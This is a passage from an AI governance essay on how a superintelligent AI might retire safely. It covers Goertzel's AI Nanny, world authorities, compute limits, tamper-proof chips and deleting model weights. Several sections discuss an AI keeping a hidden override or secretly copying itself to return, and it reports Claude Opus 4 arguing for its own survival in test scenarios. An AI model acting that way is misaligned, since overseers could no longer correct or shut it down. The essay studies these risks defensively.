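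- It is connected to powerful worldwide surveillance and controls a large number of robots.
- It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it prevents technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- It avoids actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
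- It stays open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals.
- It cedes control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny, a temporary guardian, has five premises: nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology; it becomes easier to do great damage with few resources; people become less able to monitor what others are developing; a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. After a value-extrapolating AI has governed the world, the fourth premise matters much less, since the harder system already exists. The other four still support a temporary guardian.

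He called the 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommended patience. If they had not solved it after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

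A fixed end date suits a residual guardian badly because the danger will not disappear on that date, so the guardian may only postpone the catastrophe. But an open-ended term may never end. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about Goertzel's essay, compared the Nanny to Britain's income tax. Parliament introduced the present tax as a temporary measure in 1842 and still renews it every year when it expires. A sensible compromise would be to end the guardian's term once people outside the guardian judge that the successors have shown they can stop attempts to build unaligned AI without it. Regular votes on renewal would at least make somebody look at the evidence.

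### Whether a limited guardian is easier to make safe

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to treating a Nanny AI as a shortcut. According to an entry on GreaterWrong, they suggested that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a fully aligned AI.

Several LessWrong users had made similar objections in the comments on Althaus's post. Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny would be even harder to build, because its builders face the usual difficulties and must also make it carry out one specific wish. jimrandomh pointed out that an AI can drift from its intended goals without rewriting them. If its goals mention "people" or "harm", the world may change until those words no longer refer to what its designers had in mind.

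The same user thought that the rule about majority opposition had large loopholes. Whether people object to an action depends on how it is described, and a clever AI could divide an objectionable action into several harmless-looking ones. People might also come to trust the AI so much that they objected to nothing. Staying open to correction would not solve this, since the AI could accept bad corrections as well as good ones. The more intelligent AI that is supposed to take over is also a threatening technology, and building it would require research. Carl Shulman suggested that Goertzel probably meant to prohibit only unauthorised or unsupervised work, but then somebody has to decide who gets authorisation.

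Goertzel found it wholly implausible that a Nanny was harder to build than a Friendly AI. He thought the really difficult problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself and becomes far more intelligent than its makers. A Nanny avoids this by staying roughly as it is, so he considered building one "merely" a very large engineering problem. He thought this should be manageable if the AI has explicit goals, but might be harder if its designers copied the human brain without understanding it well. Even jimrandomh agreed that freezing an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard, though only for a short period of development and testing.

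Goertzel's reply works for self-modification but not for the choice of goals. A Nanny that controls the world's robots can do enormous damage if its goals are slightly wrong, even if they never change. Narrowing its task to stopping unaligned AI doesn't remove the problem, because the surest way to prevent anybody from building one is to have no people, or to keep them all away from computers. To rule out such solutions, the guardian needs to know how much people value their lives, their privacy and their freedom to do research, and how to weigh these against a small reduction in risk. It would still need to know a great deal about human values, though less than an AI that has to plan the future.

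Muehlhauser and Salamon raised this objection when discussing what humanity should build first, and it has a different effect here. By the time a value-extrapolating AI retires, it will presumably have done most of the work of making an AI safe, so it could design a good guardian with little extra effort. But if its understanding of human values has a hidden flaw, the guardian may well inherit it. People who wanted the AI to retire because they doubted its values would be leaving much the same system in charge of the world's robots, with fewer opportunities to correct it.

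Goertzel acknowledged this risk. When asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny started, too late to undo the mistake, he answered "Oops." When asked whether its developers might secretly program it to obey only them, he replied that they had a reason not to, because others could kidnap and torture them for the password. He also recommended an open, international and democratic process. An AI about to retire could build the guardian without human developers, but somebody would then have to check that the AI had left itself no override.

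How far the AI has stepped down depends on whether people can dismiss the guardian. If nobody can, the AI has given up most of its work but kept final authority over the world's most dangerous technology. If people can dismiss the guardian, they have real authority over it, but anyone who wants to build a prohibited AI has a reason to seize the off switch or win the vote. Both problems would be smaller if dismissal required several independent bodies to agree and took effect only after a long delay. The people running the other safeguards could use the delay to prepare to work without the guardian.

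A residual guardian's task should be worded carefully. Goertzel's Nanny would be allowed to prevent any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its goals, which include ending disease and scarcity. That permission could cover encryption, private workshops or a machine for switching the Nanny off. The guardian needs a published definition of the AI systems it may stop, and it should not revise that definition itself.

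### A human world authority and the danger of tyranny

A world authority run by people would let the AI retire completely. It could inspect any site, close havens for dangerous projects and stop two states from racing each other. The vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the power to suppress activities that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the few disputes that could end in catastrophe, so states might keep their own laws, schools and taxes.

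Founding such an authority may be easier under an AI than it would be today. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with power of their own, could be dangerous and cause heavy losses, but an AI already in charge could supervise a peaceful handover. Maintaining support for the authority may be harder. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew directly out of world wars. People born under the AI's protection will have seen nothing comparable, and after a few quiet decades they may doubt that inspectors are worth paying for.

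Bostrom also gives the main argument against any singleton: if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a world of many states, neighbours may overtake a badly governed state or intervene in it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. None of these protections works in a bad singleton, and improved surveillance might allow it to last for ever. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself.

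Suppose that any government has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. With one world government, there is a 20% chance that everybody lives under tyranny. With ten equally large governments that go bad independently, the expected share of people living under tyranny is still 20%, but the chance that all ten are tyrannies at once is only about one in ten million, so people would almost always have somewhere to escape to. Division has the opposite effect on the danger from unaligned AI, because a failure under any one of the ten governments could be enough to destroy them all.

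The economist Bryan Caplan developed the argument about tyranny in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He observed that totalitarian states have tended to end through military defeat or because a new generation of leaders lost faith in the system, often after comparing it with richer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies, and its leaders would have no richer countries to compare it with. Longer lives for its rulers, or better ways to select loyal ones, could also remove the danger that new leaders would lose faith. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained.

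These numbers are guesses, as he acknowledged, but they can be compared with the risk from AI. Suppose the yearly risk from unaligned AI is 0.25% without a common authority, and an authority would cut it to a tenth. Over a thousand years, the chance of catastrophe is 92% without the authority, while the chance of either an AI catastrophe or Caplan's tyranny is about 42% with it, so the authority is clearly worth having. If the yearly risk without an authority is only 0.025%, the chance of catastrophe over the same period is 22% without the authority, and the chance of one disaster or the other is 27% with it. Anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is less bad than extinction would still have some reason to prefer the authority.

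Caplan's argument also applies to a residual guardian. A guardian doesn't age or hand over to a new generation, so if it became oppressive, its rule would not end in either of these usual ways. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both reply that power tends to corrupt humans, but not minds in general. They are probably right that a well-built machine would not become greedy, but an incorruptible machine with the wrong goals would be at least as hard to remove as a dictator.

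Nielsen wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions, including the market, without risking irreversible catastrophe. He suggests making it profitable to develop protective technology and taxing technologies that harm others, perhaps including dangerous AI. He admits that he struggles with how to bring this about. Such measures could reduce the number of attempts to build dangerous AI, and they concentrate much less power than a world government does. But a tax may not deter a team that believes its AI will soon make money irrelevant.

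### A shared code with mutual enforcement

The remaining possibility is that independent powers adopt the same rules about AI and enforce them on one another. A developer who broke the rules in one country would then face enforcement by all the others. If this shared code covered enough of what the powers did, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even though there would be no central government to seize or overthrow.

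Bostrom's condition that enough agents must follow the code, and be able to monitor it, can be hard to meet. For example, a state might expect to gain 10 units of wealth from a prohibited project and to lose 30 if the whole world stopped trading with it. If others have a 50% chance of noticing the project, the expected loss exceeds the gain only when countries with more than two-thirds of the state's trade would join the boycott. If they have a 90% chance, about 37% is enough. Better monitoring therefore lets a smaller group of states get the code started.

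But this reasoning applies only to builders who expect to keep living in a world where others can punish them. A government that thinks its AI will give it control of the world won't be deterred by a loss of trade. The code must therefore commit its members to stopping such a project before it is complete, by force if necessary. Each member might prefer to let another take that risk, and two powerful members could agree to ignore each other's violations. Members may also honestly disagree about whether a particular system is dangerous. A central authority can settle such a dispute by decree, but equals may still be arguing when the system is finished. It would also be difficult to keep members to their promises over many generations.

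The members could use their own AI systems to watch one another. This would help make up for the ability lost when the value-extrapolating AI retired, without putting any single machine in charge. It would fail if most of the systems shared a flaw, which is likely if they all descended from the retired AI.

### Which conditions favour which arrangement

Leaving no common authority is reasonable if defence has a large advantage, or if building a dangerous AI takes so much money and equipment that only a few stable states could do it and none of them wants to. The risk should be within the agreed limit even when the weakest of those states runs its own safeguards. Leaving no authority also becomes more attractive the more people fear a permanent tyranny.

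A shared code suits a somewhat more dangerous world, in which prohibited projects are large and slow enough for outsiders to notice. It works better if there are several powers of similar strength, since a dominant one could ignore the others. The powers must also agree in advance on what counts as a violation and be able to act before a project is finished.

A human world authority is the better option if some states would shelter builders of unaligned AI or refuse inspection, provided that people can find and stop projects with tools they understand. It should have narrow powers, and the regions should keep enough independence to resist it if it exceeds those powers, but not so much that they could build a dangerous AI unobserved, since that would defeat the authority's purpose.

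A residual guardian is easiest to justify if small groups can build a dangerous AI faster than any human institution can respond. People must also be very confident in the guardian's goals, and therefore usually in those of the AI that designed it. If they lack this confidence and small groups can build a dangerous AI that quickly, none of the four arrangements is good enough, and the value-extrapolating AI should not step down fully yet. The planners would first have to make a dangerous AI much harder to build, so that fewer groups could attempt it and each attempt took longer.

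## Limiting the hardware on which a new AI could be built

The usual proposal for making a dangerous AI harder to build is to limit compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A builder also needs algorithms and data, but anyone can copy those and carry them over a border unnoticed. Chips are easier to track. An AI chip cost about $30,000 in 2025, and training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

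### Why compute is the usual point of control

Few companies can make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain in arguing for a draft treaty. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still watch most of the world's production by visiting a few factories.

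Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they take up a lot of space and draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues measure their capacity in H100s, after an Nvidia chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second. They think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A retirement plan that relies on compute limits therefore also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a large project.

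These are facts about 2025, and a value-extrapolating AI that governed for decades could change them. It could let chip-making spread to every large town or keep it in a few known factories. Limiting the number of factories would probably be one of the easiest things it could do for its successors.

### What to register and what to prohibit

A register of every processor would include phones and games consoles. Scher and colleagues found no sharp line between AI chips and other chips, so their main rule applies to the total capacity of a cluster. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work on the same job over a network. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very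 few individuals.

The draft's limits, which its authors call best guesses, are as follows:

| Activity | Limit in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training without approval | Up to 10^22 FLOP |
| Training with approval and monitoring | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Prohibited training | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Prohibited further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB of memory |
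| Time allowed for moving larger clusters into declared facilities | 120 days |

The limit on cluster size makes the training limits harder to break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A prohibited run on one legal cluster is therefore possible but slow. Twenty-four such clusters working together could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if communication between them caused no delay. The draft would treat them as a single illegal cluster, but somebody would have to notice that they were connected.

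*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers several responses to this kind of distributed training. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent team might disguise it. How much this matters depends on the size of the run. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 2,400 clusters of 16 H100s for a year and cost about $1.2 billion, and a group that could hide that many clusters could probably hide a data centre.

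The prohibition at 10^24 FLOP was strict even when Scher and colleagues wrote it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about three times that much compute, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists which compute to monitor during a halt as a question that still needs research.

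Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep using existing AI systems because they judged that those systems were not catastrophically dangerous. That assumption would probably fail after a value-extrapolating AI had governed, because a superintelligent AI may leave behind models that are catastrophically dangerous. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett puts the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of a legal, unmonitored cluster. So the 16-chip limit gives little protection against somebody who already has a dangerous model, and the planners would need either a much lower limit or good evidence that no copies survive.

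### Existing chips and new factories

Monitoring the factories and letting old chips wear out may not be enough because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months, so today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after two years. But 40,000 hidden H100s would still be enough for a very large training run, even if there were a billion monitored chips elsewhere.

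The draft therefore requires governments to find the existing clusters as well. They must submit a register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Scher and colleagues considered giving large sites an earlier deadline than small ones, which would help the inspectors but also give cheats more time to hide chips.

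Destroying all the chips and factories would be safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what a prohibited project requires, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They rejected this option because the chips have so many good uses. Their compromise allows the coalition to cap yearly production, so that factories can replace old chips without building up a stockpile.

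A retiring AI could do much of this work better than governments can. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, whereas an AI that already governs both could count the chips itself. It could also stop people from stockpiling chips in the years between announcing its retirement and leaving. Barnett expects states to stockpile if they see a prohibition coming, and a powerful AI's departure would give them an even stronger reason to do so.

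The successors would then depend on the AI's inventory, so they should compare it with factory records and visit some sites at random. If 1% of sites held unregistered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those sites about 95% of the time. The successors should also keep the number of factories small. Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, and recommends that small users rent computing from large data centres instead of buying their own hardware.

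### Chips that refuse unauthorised work

Even with a perfect register of chips, the successors would not know what the chips were doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares the problem with nuclear inspections. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a prohibited computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. Several groups have therefore proposed building the rules into the hardware.

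*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such design, called flexHEG. The manufacturer seals one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor can sign and encrypt data, so thousands of devices can jointly prove something about a large job without revealing its contents. It can also enforce rules, which might include a limit on the total operations in a training run. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chips.

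*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open-source hardware whose rules people can update. The retiring AI's successors would need to update the limit, since one that is safe in one decade may be much too high in the next. But whoever can sign an update can also remove the limit, or shut down the computers that a rival's economy depends on. It would be sensible to require signatures from several independent bodies, and to replace every key that the retiring AI has known.

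A chip could also prove where it is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 600 km away. This fails if somebody can extract the key and put it in another device near the server. Barnett wants future AI chips to have tamper-resistant location checks that nobody can switch off, so that a chip must confirm its location to work.

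The same principle works for permission in general. A smuggler can block a shutdown order to a stolen chip, but a chip that needs a new licence every month will stop when its licence expires. However, all the world's chips would stop if the licensing body collapsed. The successors could reduce this danger with several licensing offices and a grace period, although stolen chips would also keep running during the grace period.

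In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed stricter hardware that would run a program only if the program came with a mathematical proof that it obeyed a given specification. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but a short, simple program can check it. This would be useful when an AI is retiring, because people could accept its proofs without having to trust it. However, nobody knows how to define an unaligned AI mathematically, whereas a limit such as "this program stops after 10^22 operations" is easy to define. Proofs would therefore enforce crude limits very reliably, provided that the chip was built as designed and nobody had altered it.

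That proviso is the main weakness of all these proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that checks on the chip itself would give the clearest view of what it computes, but face severe and unsolved security problems, some of them inherent in high-performance chips. Somebody would also have to track down the factories, and perhaps the older clusters, before locked chips could provide any assurance. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that developing mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret would take two to five years. Until then, they would use on-site inspectors and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

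A superintelligent AI might well solve these problems before it retired. The successors would then have to protect a design they might not fully understand from owners with decades to experiment on it. If every chip had the same enclosure, a method of opening one would work on all of them. Using two or three different designs would be more expensive, but any one method would then open only some of the chips.

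### The compute floor

The compute floor is the least compute needed to build a dangerous AI at a given date. A limit on hardware protects people only while no unmonitored group has that much. The floor falls as better algorithms and data let researchers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example. If a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and the requirement fell threefold each year, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024.

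The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models up to 2023 and only the first stage of their training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in February 2026, compares it with later estimates. With updated data, the 95% interval around the threefold rate runs from 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a main estimate of six times a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across families of models. A more direct comparison of models in the same paper gives about ten times, but individual results range from 2 to 400. Ho also guesses ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

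MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. For each of a series of ability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16× per year and a weighted average is about 60×. The author's overall estimate for the following year was lower, at 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

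The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was unreliable because it gave about 2 for one ability level and about 30,000 for another. He first blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that point after a new calculation without them still gave 16 and 44. He added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, and that many of them use extra compute when answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, he agreed that three was too low for this kind of progress.

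Catch-up is the rate at which others can cheaply reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved. This rate is more relevant after the old AI steps down, because that AI will have shown that superintelligence is possible. But catching up is often quick because the new model learns from the outputs of a bigger one. If no such model is available, the minimum hardware needed to build a new AI should fall more slowly.

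Other evidence suggests slower progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that efficiency grows only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed, which leaves out any gains from better data. An earlier paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues had found. The individual innovations they tested or surveyed accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help large runs far more than small ones: the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

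If that is right, secret projects on a few chips would benefit much less from past progress than the headline rates imply. I would not base a plan for the AI to step down on this, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP but the conclusion extends to runs 100,000 times as large.

### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous AI takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to build on the day the old AI steps down. One H100 running for a year at about 40% of its rated speed does 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the run would take 38,000 chips about a year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(38,000) / ln(r) years to fall to what one chip can do in a year. The table also gives the times for it to fall to the draft's prohibited level and to what a legal cluster of 16 chips can do in a year.

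| Yearly improvement | Falls to 10^24 FLOP | 16 chips for a year | One chip for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 13 years | 17 years | 22 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

The first column of dates matters most to an inspector, because after those dates somebody could build the dangerous AI in a training run that the rules allow with approval. The second column shows when an unmonitored cluster becomes enough to build it. At a threefold change per year, a tenfold error in the starting figure moves each date by only about two years.

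Even the slowest rate in the table is far too fast for a plan that must last for centuries. To keep the requirement above one chip-year for a thousand years, the yearly improvement would have to be no more than about 1%. Hardware limits can therefore give the successors some years to build other safeguards, but the limits can stay effective for much longer only if something also holds back research.

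Limiting chips would slow algorithmic research somewhat, which would help the limits last longer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only people with enough compute to use them, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. But the paper also suggests that researchers under a long-term limit might get steadily better at using small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent, and this would undermine the limit.

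The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of researchers' compute, so cutting their compute by 99% would leave research at a tenth of its previous pace. And if AI systems can do the research, they may improve one another's software without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, if such a feedback loop is possible, hardware constraints would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably slow this loop, but he does not rule it out.

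### What the human brain suggests about the floor

The starting figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is an assumption, and nobody knows the true floor. A successful project would show that the floor was no higher than the compute it had used, but by then it would be too late to set the limit. A failed project would show little about the floor, since a better algorithm might have succeeded on the same chips.

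The brain is our only example of hardware that supports general intelligence. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated its computing power at about 10^14 operations a second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later suggested 10^16. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, and his main method gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought that 10^15, roughly the rated speed of one H100 GPU, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

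Thirty years of learning at 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the level at which the draft agreement prohibits training. Carlsmith's range gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. One H100 could perform the lowest of these totals in about nine months.

This comparison does not establish a minimum. Each person starts learning with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a builder would have to find an equally good design. But evolution was constrained by slow cells and a limited food supply, and a machine might learn more efficiently than a person. An unaligned AI may also need to be much more capable than one person to take over the world, although it could run many copies of itself. The safest conclusion for planners is that a dangerous AI might one day need no more than a few present-day chips, and that a limit of 10^24 FLOP could already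 be too high to stop somebody who knew how to build one.

### If the retiring AI leaves better hardware

The estimate of 9.6 years until one affordable chip is enough to build a new AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips don't improve. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year. If this continues, the estimate falls to 7.8 years.

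An AI that governs for a long time could make a much bigger difference. If computing became 33,000 times cheaper, as in the earlier example of a thirty-year rule, a chip at today's H100 price would be 33,000 times as fast as an H100. It could do 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough to finish the whole run in about 14 months without any improvement in algorithms. The draft's cluster limit would then equal about one two-thousandth of a chip. Nobody could enforce that limit without inspecting every home, and if the successors raised it to avoid such inspections, one person could train a dangerous AI.

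Better chip manufacturing might weaken hardware limits even more. Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without today's enormous plants, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. But a value-extrapolating AI may have had decades to develop them before stepping down, and it would be a much better engineer than humans are. If it left behind a machine that could make chips in a garage, counting chips would be pointless, and the successors would have to control the machines or their raw materials instead.

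The AI could avoid much of this by keeping its best hardware for itself and taking it out of use before retiring. Or it could give people fast chips that suit particular jobs but train AI badly. Either choice would be much easier before the best hardware became common. People who have had that hardware for twenty years will have built their hospitals and factories around it, and may well refuse to give it up. Planners should therefore decide early in the AI's rule what hardware people will get, even if its retirement is a long way off.

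### What civilian uses would lose

Scher and colleagues tried to keep these losses small. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the coalition could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other specialised uses from the training limits. Large data centres could remain privately owned. Someone with a smaller cluster might have to move it into a monitored facility and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

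Society would still go without whatever a more capable general AI could have done, which might include curing diseases. Slowing the connections between chips helps to prevent training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model, but scientists may also need fast connections for large calculations. The losses would grow as the amount of hardware needed to build a new AI fell. A limit that at first affects only AI companies would later reach universities and hospitals, and eventually personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor personal computers, and think it would be wrong to do so anyway.

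Successors who are uploaded minds would live on chips. Suppose each runs on the equivalent of one H100, which may be far too little if an upload has to copy the brain in detail. A city of a million uploaded minds would then have enough compute to finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about six days at full speed. A cap on total compute is out of the question there, because treating the city as an illegal cluster would mean evicting or killing its inhabitants. The city would need hardware that can distinguish running a mind from training an AI. That hardware would have to be extremely reliable, because a chip that wrongly blocked a mind from running could kill someone.

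## Handling the models, code and knowledge left behind

Limits on hardware mainly hinder people who have to train a new AI. Someone with a copy of the retired AI could skip most of the training and change its goals. The AI's weaker models and published discoveries could also save a builder years of work.

The planners can destroy each thing the AI leaves behind, seal it in storage, release it to everyone, or keep it in use under joint custody, which requires several independent bodies to approve each use.

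| What is left | Destroy | Seal | Release | Joint custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own weights and code | Prevents theft, but gives up the best help in an emergency | Keeps that help available, but somebody may steal it | Lets anyone change its goals | Means the AI has only partly stepped down |
| Copies and backups | Best for nearly all of them, though hard to prove | One spare protects against accidental loss | As dangerous as releasing the original | Holders can check on one another |
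| Weaker models | Safest for any that can do AI research | Keeps them for later needs | Reasonable if they stay harmless after anyone retrains them | Lets hospitals use strong models that they cannot copy |
| Discoveries | Hardly possible once people have read them | Works only for unpublished results | Best for medicine and most science | Suits results that both inspectors and builders could use |
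| People who learned from it | Out of the question | Their skills fade if they neither practise nor teach | They work and teach freely | They work for the inspectors |

### The AI's own weights

Even an AI with excellent values would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to cause a catastrophe, even if it is harmless now.

Destroying every copy would remove this danger, but the AI may be the only system able to defeat an unaligned AI that somebody has already built. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.25%, as in the earlier example, and reactivating the AI would prevent a fifth of these catastrophes. A sealed copy lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points a year, so it is worth keeping only if the yearly chance of a disastrous theft is below 0.05%. If the other safeguards have already cut the risk to 0.001%,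 the chance of such a theft has to be below one in 500,000 a year, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that. The case for keeping the copy therefore weakens as the successors get better at protecting themselves. They could seal the AI at first and destroy it once their own safeguards have proved reliable.

To seal it, they could encrypt the weights and divide the key among seven bodies, so that any five can rebuild the key but any four learn nothing about it. If each body independently has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least five do is about 0.02%. If each also has a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance that fewer than five shares survive is about 2.6%. Requiring only three shares would swap these figures. A war or a conspiracy could affect several bodies at once, so the real chances are probably higher.

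Some AI companies already preserve retired models. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It also hopes to make its models less likely to resist retirement. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when it had no ethical way to object.

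An AI that doesn't want people to destroy it has a reason to hide a copy of itself, and a credible promise to store it instead weakens that reason. A genuine value-extrapolating AI should not need the promise, but the people checking it may be unable to tell whether it is genuine. Storing today's retired models is a limited precedent, because stealing them would probably do far less harm than stealing a superintelligence.

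### Why deletion is hard to prove

Barnett argues that once other states know a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weights are ordinary files, and engineers routinely save backups and intermediate versions.

An inspector can test whether a single machine has erased its memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for doing this on small, cheap devices. In the simplest one, the inspector sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. A device that has stored all the data has no room left for its old contents. It could cheat by keeping the old contents and having another computer supply the answers, so earlier methods required cutting it off from all communication. In the new methods,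 the inspector times each answer instead, which exposes a helper too far away to reply quickly. If a device had kept 1% of its old contents and could not guess the missing data, 500 requests would catch it about 99.3% of the time.

A copy of the model could still exist on another machine, and cryptographic proofs about the model itself do not rule this out. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes how a device can prove, without revealing the weights, that it has altered a model to make it forget something. The old version may still survive in an archive. According to *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), even an auditable record of deleting some training data does not establish that the data is gone from backups, caches and checkpoints.

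Suppose inspectors can be 99.9% sure that no copy remains at each site where the AI once ran, and their mistakes are independent between sites. With 50 sites, there is about a 5% chance that a copy survives somewhere, and with 1,000 sites about a 63% chance. The AI should therefore run in as few places as possible throughout its rule, and people should log every copy from the beginning, because the log would be very hard to reconstruct at the end.

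Inspectors also have to consider any copies the AI made secretly. A flawed AI that intended to return would understand the inspectors' methods better than they did. The successors should plan as though one copy might survive, which means monitoring the hardware that could run it. Barnett suggests checking that chips run only approved models, but inspectors would have to do this even on small clusters, and he thinks it might be prohibitively difficult.

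### Weaker models and how long a lead lasts

People will probably depend on many of the AI's weaker models. The successors can let people use these models without copying them by keeping the weights on guarded servers that answer queries. Handing over the weights is irreversible. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which is about recovering personal data from trained models, counts even sharing weights with one known partner as a permanent release. Anyone who has the weights can run unlimited queries and inspect the model itself, so the people approving a release must allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

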